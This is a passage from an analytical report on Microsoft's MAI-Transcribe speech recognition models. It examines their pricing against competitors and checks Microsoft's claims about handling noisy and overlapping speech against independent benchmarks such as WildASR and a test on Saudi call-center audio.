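Amazon's price in April is uncertain. A guide by Wring (2026), dated March 15, put Amazon Transcribe at $0.024 a minute, or $1.44 an hour, and TrustRadius' *Pricing Overview for Amazon Transcribe* lists the same rate. But in August, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Pricing* gave $0.006 a minute for recorded files, the same as Microsoft's price. Amazon may have cut its price between March and August, or the guide may have been out of date. So Microsoft was either 75% cheaper than Amazon or the same price. Microsoft's model was probably more accurate, since Amazon Transcribe had an English error rate of 4.1% in November.

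Amazon charges for at least 15 seconds per request, so a five-second voice command costs three times as much as it would if billed for its actual length. Microsoft bills by the second, according to its *Azure AI Speech pricing*.

Google's Gemini models are a stronger challenge to Suleyman's claim that Microsoft's model was the cheapest. At its November price, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost less than a fifth as much as MAI-Transcribe-1, so the claim was wrong unless Google's price was several times higher in April. But Flash-Lite made more errors. The gap in English was 0.4 percentage points, or about 36 errors per hour of audio at 150 words a minute. A customer who chose Microsoft's model paid about 29 cents more per hour to avoid them, which is less than a cent per error. That is good value for a company that pays people to correct transcripts, but a company that only needs searchable recordings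 might prefer Flash-Lite.

Gemini 3 Flash, which Google had also released before April, came closer on accuracy. On its "High" setting, it had a 2.9% error rate in November and cost $0.25 an hour. It ran at 20 times real time, compared with 69 for MAI-Transcribe-1 at launch. Microsoft's model was better value for customers who cared about speed, but Gemini 3 Flash may have been the better buy for others.

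### Why price is weak evidence of GPU cost

A price has to cover staff, networks, support and profit as well as GPUs, and a company can also sell below cost to win customers. The $0.36 price therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the GPU cost, and only if Microsoft wasn't losing money on each hour of audio. With GPUs at $2 an hour, a service that transcribed one file at a time at 69 times real time would spend about 3 cents on GPUs per hour of audio if it used one GPU and 23 cents if it used eight, and either amount would leave room for a profit.

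Prices for the same model also vary widely. In late November, the hosting company Groq charged $0.04 per audio hour for Whisper-large-v3 Turbo, a faster version of Whisper, while Telnyx charged $0.90. Some of that 22-fold difference may reflect costs, since Groq's service was 12 times as fast, but the prices alone don't show how much is profit. The gap between price and cost is clearer for Parakeet. Amazon's engineers reported running it themselves for a fraction of a cent per audio hour, while Together AI charged $0.09, at least nine times as much.

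Microsoft seems to have taken the $0.36 price from an older product. Jha (2025), a moderator from Microsoft's external staff, gave the same price for Azure's fast transcription in a November 2025 support forum answer (*How much is the pricing of using the diarization add on feature*). According to Microsoft's documentation, developers use MAI-Transcribe through an interface called LLM Speech. A note on the company's price page lists the same price and billing code for LLM Speech and fast transcription.

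Microsoft AI wrote at launch that it was "passing efficiency gains directly to customers", but if Jha's figure was right, customers of the older service got no price cut. They could switch and get faster transcripts for the same price, but would lose the speaker labels that Jha said fast transcription included.

### The cut to $0.10

Microsoft kept the price at $0.36 per hour of audio for version 1.5 in June, then charged $0.10 for version 2 in September. eWeek calculated the cut at about 72%. A call center that transcribes 10,000 hours a month would pay $1,000 a month instead of $3,600.

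Microsoft AI attributed version 2's low price to its "speed and throughput", but prices haven't fallen in proportion to gains in speed. At launch, version 1.5 was four times as fast as version 1 and cost the same. Version 2 was about 1.5 times as fast as version 1.5 and cost 72% less. Competition may better explain the timing of the price cut, since OpenAI had lowered its price to $0.27 an hour with GPT-Transcribe in July.

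The $0.10 price is also temporary. Microsoft AI announced that it would last until the end of the year, and the Azure price page lists December 31, 2026 as the last day. Microsoft hasn't announced a price for January. A promotional price is even weaker evidence of running costs than a regular one, because a company can afford to lose money on it for a few months.

Microsoft AI called version 2 the "cheapest speech recognition model in the world", but the November list included cheaper ones. Groq charged $0.04 an hour for Whisper Turbo, less than half the price of version 2, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also cheaper, though both were less accurate. China Telecom's preview model tied version 2 on English accuracy and cost slightly less, at $0.09 an hour, but ran at only 16 times real time.

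Microsoft charges more than five times as much to transcribe live speech as it does for finished recordings. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026) quotes Artificial Analysis' figure of $0.54 an hour for the live version, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming.

Version 2.5 also costs $0.10 an hour. In the December 3 announcement, Microsoft gave no end date for this price and didn't describe it as an offer. Customers may therefore be able to keep paying $0.10 after December by switching to version 2.5, although it is still a preview and Microsoft could change the price.

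## How well the model handles noisy audio

At launch, Microsoft AI said that MAI-Transcribe-1 reliably handles background noise, poor recordings and overlapping speech, but it published no error rate for any of them. The one independent accuracy test of the model included some noisy recordings but did not score them separately.

### The three demonstrations

Microsoft AI supported the claim with three recordings, made in a café, in an office and at a concert. Their transcripts total about 125 words, or less than a minute of speech.

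In the café transcript, the model correctly transcribed both times the traveller mentions, "10 p.m." and "6 p.m.", which an airline would need to change the flight. In the office transcript, the speaker switches languages mid-sentence: "¿podemos please checar que esté prendido my transcribe one?" (roughly, "can we please check that my transcribe one is on?"). "My transcribe one" is probably the model's name, with "MAI" pronounced "my". If so, Microsoft's demonstration contains the kind of mistake that keyword biasing, which version 1 lacked, is meant to prevent.

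Selected examples show that a model can transcribe a difficult recording well, but not how often it does. If a model got one word in ten wrong in noisy places, and its errors were independent, it would still transcribe about 1.2% of 42-word clips perfectly (0.9^42). A company that tried 100 such clips would have a 70% chance of finding at least one flawless transcript. Nothing suggests that Microsoft chose its clips this way, but readers can't rule it out, because the company didn't say how many recordings it tried. It also didn't say how loud the noise was or how rival models did on the same clips.

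The transcripts don't show how well the model handles overlapping speech. The café and concert transcripts each contain one person's request. The office transcript may include several people, but it is a single block of text without speaker labels, so readers can't tell whether anyone talked at the same time.

### What Microsoft disclosed about the training data

A model usually copes better with noise if its training data included noisy speech. The AI Economy reported that Microsoft trained MAI-Transcribe-1 on a mix of human-curated transcripts and machine-transcribed data. An undated Microsoft page adds only that the company used "representative multilingual corpora". Neither gives the number of hours of training audio, its sources or the share that was noisy.

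Machine transcripts let a developer train on far more audio than people could transcribe. But they contain more mistakes when the recording is noisy, and a model trained on them may learn to repeat those mistakes. One safeguard is to compare two machine transcripts of the same audio. Abdelkhalik (2026), in *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go*, used this method to train a speech recognizer on Saudi phone calls, giving full weight to segments whose two transcripts differed by at most 25% of characters and dropping those that differed by more than 45%. But such a filter probably removes many of the noisiest recordings.

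Developers can also train a model on clean, accurately transcribed recordings after degrading the sound. Abdelkhalik compared two versions of a recognizer, one trained partly on clean television speech and the other partly on the same speech at telephone quality. On telephone-quality test recordings, the first had an error rate of 52.3% and the second 51.6%, so degrading the training data helped only slightly. Microsoft hasn't said whether it used either technique.

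### Adding noise at a set level

To measure the effect of noise, testers often take clean recordings with known transcripts and add noise at a chosen level. They express that level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power ÷ noise power)

At 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise. At 0 dB, the two are equal, and below zero the noise is stronger.

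For example, suppose a recording of café chatter has half the power of a speech recording, and the tester wants an SNR of 10 dB. The chatter should have a tenth of the speech's power, so a program reduces the chatter to a fifth of its original power and adds the two recordings together. The spoken words haven't changed, so the tester can use the same reference transcript and attribute any extra errors to the noise.

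Testers repeat this at several levels and plot the error rate against the SNR. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant, gives these results for the assistant's transcription of read speech:

| SNR | Speech power compared with noise power | WER |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 times | 7.24% |
| 10 dB | 10 times | 9.29% |
| 5 dB | About 3 times | 10.58% |

The three rows don't cover the same recordings. The 20 dB result comes from 1,319 recordings and the 5 dB result from 672, so some of the increase may be due to which recordings the testers used.

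An average error rate can also hide the worst failures. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of echo to FLEURS recordings and transcribed them with Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio model. The overall error rate rose gradually, but the 90th percentile (the rate that the worst tenth of recordings exceed) rose faster. The researchers suggest setting a limit at the amount of echo where the 90th percentile starts to rise sharply. Beyond that limit, a voice agent could decline to transcribe the audio.

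### Echo, phone lines and damaged recordings

Background noise is only one of the things that can go wrong with a recording. Tay and colleagues, who work at the company Boson AI, built a test set called WildASR that covers several others separately. They took FLEURS sentences and recordings of real conversations in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then applied one kind of distortion at a time. The table shows the average English error rates of seven models, among them Whisper-large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro:

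| Distortion | What the testers simulated | FLEURS sentences | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | A room where sound takes 0.4 to 1.6 seconds to fade | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distance | A microphone 4 to 16 metres from the speaker | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline or internet call | Compression with the G.711 standard | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Older mobile call | Compression with the GSM standard | 5.2% | 22.9% |
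| Noise gaps | Three or five short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| Clipping | A recording so loud that its peaks are cut off | 15.6% | 30.6% |

Even without distortion, the models made almost five times as many errors on conversations as on FLEURS sentences. A low FLEURS score, such as version 1's 3.8%, is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will transcribe ordinary conversation, let alone conversation in a noisy room.

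The effects also vary by language. Noise gaps in conversations raised the average error rate by 10 percentage points in Chinese but by 119 points in Japanese, to 138.7%, because the models added many words nobody had said. People could still understand the recordings, with an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from WildASR.

Other parts of WildASR cover accents, children, older adults, very short phrases and speech that breaks off mid-sentence. Even the best of the seven models had an error rate of 18.2% on English-speaking children. The researchers used recordings of real children because computer-generated voices were too easy. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 3.7% on computer-generated child speech and 21.7% on the real recordings.

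### Invented words

Tay and colleagues report a hallucination error rate, which measures errors of meaning, alongside word error rate, because a single invented word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In their example, "no I can" becomes "no I can't". On Chinese speech mixed with English, Deepgram's Nova 2 model had a word-level error rate of 33.7% but a hallucination error rate of 68.4%.

*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026), a study of how hallucinations arise inside speech models, includes an example from a WildASR recording with noise gaps. The speaker said "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur", but the model wrote "other things about her that look like a". The transcript has six errors in 15 words, a word error rate of 40%. It reads almost like normal English, so someone who hadn't heard the recording might not notice that the birds and the dinosaur were missing.

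Microsoft published no figure for invented words in version 1's transcripts.

### Why overlapping speech is hard to score

When two people talk at once, there is no single correct order for their words. Suppose one person asks "can you send it today" while the other is already answering "yes by five". The reference transcript lists the question and then the answer:

- **Reference:** can you send it today yes by five
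- **Model:** can you yes send it by five today

The model recognized all eight words correctly, but the scoring program counts two insertions and two deletions between the two texts, so the word error rate is 50%.

Diarization, which labels the speakers, allows a fairer comparison. A program can collect each person's words and compare them with that person's part of the reference. The model's "speaker 0" could be either person, so the program tries every way of matching the labels to the people and keeps the lowest error rate. The result is called the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. In the example, a model with perfect labels would score 0%. A model that gave "today" to the wrong person would score 25%, because the mistake counts as one missing word and one extra word.

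Version 1 had no diarization, so testers couldn't have used cpWER to check who said what. They could have used a score that accepts any word order that keeps each speaker's words in sequence, but it would not have shown whether words were attributed to the right speaker.

### Noise is much harder than music

The voice AI company Hume AI tested 40 speech recognition systems on real noisy recordings in English and published the results in July 2026. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 460 clips from online videos, about 40 minutes in total. In 315 clips, someone speaks over noise such as traffic, a crowd or a restaurant, and in the other 145 the background is mostly instrumental music. At least three people corrected a machine transcript of each clip, and a further review settled their disagreements.

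| Systems | WER with background noise | WER with background music |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best systems overall | 12.46% to 19.51% | 2.63% to 3.96% |
| Median of all systems | 20.45% | 4.84% |
| CrisperWhisper, the most extreme case | 57.20% | 7.33% |

For speech at 150 words a minute, the ten best systems would make 19 to 29 errors a minute with background noise, but four to six with music. Ayllon and colleagues attribute the difference to voices in the noise, such as the chatter in a restaurant. A model can learn to ignore a guitar more easily than these voices because a guitar doesn't sound like speech.

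This explanation is plausible, but the design can't prove it. The noise and music clips come from different videos, with different speakers and sentences, and the researchers didn't set the signal-to-noise ratio. Some of the gap could exist because the noise was louder than the music or the speakers in the noise clips were harder to understand.

Rankings also changed with the type of speech. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led on background audio, accents and emotional speech, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate on conversations, at 6.45%.

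No MAI model took part, although version 1 was available at the time. The two Microsoft entries were an Azure Speech model from October 2025 and Phi-4-multimodal, a general-purpose model. Version 1 was close to the leading models on the independent English test in April, so an error rate of 12% to 20% is more realistic for noisy English than 3.8%, though this is only a guess.

Removing noise before transcription may not help. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of WhisperX, a system built on Whisper, on police-style body-camera audio with noise and overlapping voices. WhisperX made 157 errors in 484 words, an error rate of 32.4%. The researchers adjusted only the volume of the audio because software that cleans up speech had consistently increased errors in earlier trials. Such software can remove parts of the speech along with the noise.

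### What Microsoft published for later versions

Results for later versions can't be used to judge how well version 1 handles noisy audio, because Microsoft hasn't said how much the models have in common. A later version could do better or worse than version 1 because of changes made after April.

Microsoft AI claimed that versions 1.5 and 2 resist noise better, but the only evidence it cited was their general English results from Artificial Analysis.

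For version 2.5, Microsoft finally cited tests on difficult audio:

| Test | Type of audio | Result Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| WildASR | Distorted recordings, accents, unusual speech | Lowest error rate of the models tested |
| DavidAI multilingual leaderboard | Unscripted conversations in 21 languages | 1st |
| DavidAI diarization leaderboard | Recordings with several speakers | 3rd |
| cpWER, Chinese meetings | Meetings | 1st |
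| cpWER, English meetings | Meetings | 2nd, behind NVIDIA's Nemotron |

The WildASR results are much better evidence than three demonstrations, but they are rankings. The announcement shows them in a chart image and gives no error rates for them in the text. A model could rank first with an error rate of 5% or 25%, depending on how the other models did.

WildASR tests only part of Microsoft's April claim. Its noise comes in gaps between stretches of speech, so no test adds background noise while someone is talking, as in a busy café. Tay and colleagues say they also left out overlapping speakers. A first place on WildASR is therefore mainly evidence about poor recordings, unusual voices and invented words. The meeting results are more relevant to overlapping speech, although Microsoft didn't say how often people in those meetings talked at once.

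Microsoft said that version 2.5 made 66% fewer word diarization errors (words assigned to the wrong speaker) than version 2 in complex meetings. If version 2 had assigned nine words in 100 to the wrong speaker, version 2.5 would misassign about three.

### An independent test on Saudi calls

Abdelkhalik's study includes an outside test of MAI-Transcribe-2 on difficult speech, using clips from a public set of Saudi call-center dialogues. It compares 15 systems, most of them on the same 61 clips. These are some of the results:

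| System | WER, original audio | WER, simulated telephone audio | Character error rate, original audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Transcribe | 18.84% | 19.21% | 8.14% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 26.50% | 25.70% | 9.78% |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 27.28% | 24.32% | 9.12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 31.33% | 29.73% | 13.05% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 44.35% | 46.74% | 22.84% |

MAI-Transcribe-2 came third on the original audio, 8.4 percentage points behind OpenAI's model. This contrasts with Microsoft's multilingual rankings, in which version 2 beat GPT-Transcribe, but the sample is very small. The full set of 92 clips has only 854 words, so the 61 clips contain roughly 570. All the clips come from two recordings, each with one side of a conversation. Only Abdelkhalik checked the reference transcripts.

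MAI-Transcribe-2's error rate was three points lower with telephone compression than without it, even though compression removes information from the audio. The difference is probably due to chance, which suggests that a gap of a few points between two systems here is weak evidence that one is better. OpenAI's lead over Microsoft is larger, but Abdelkhalik didn't test whether it was statistically significant.

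The two models' character error rates, 8.14% and 9.12%, were also much closer than their word error rates. Many of MAI-Transcribe-2's extra word errors may therefore be small spelling differences, which are common in Arabic dialects because they have no standard written form. In the one clip that Abdelkhalik prints in full, the model made two errors in 11 words. One was an extra letter at the start of a verb. The other was a second ما ("not"). Two other systems also wrote the word twice, so the speaker may have repeated it.
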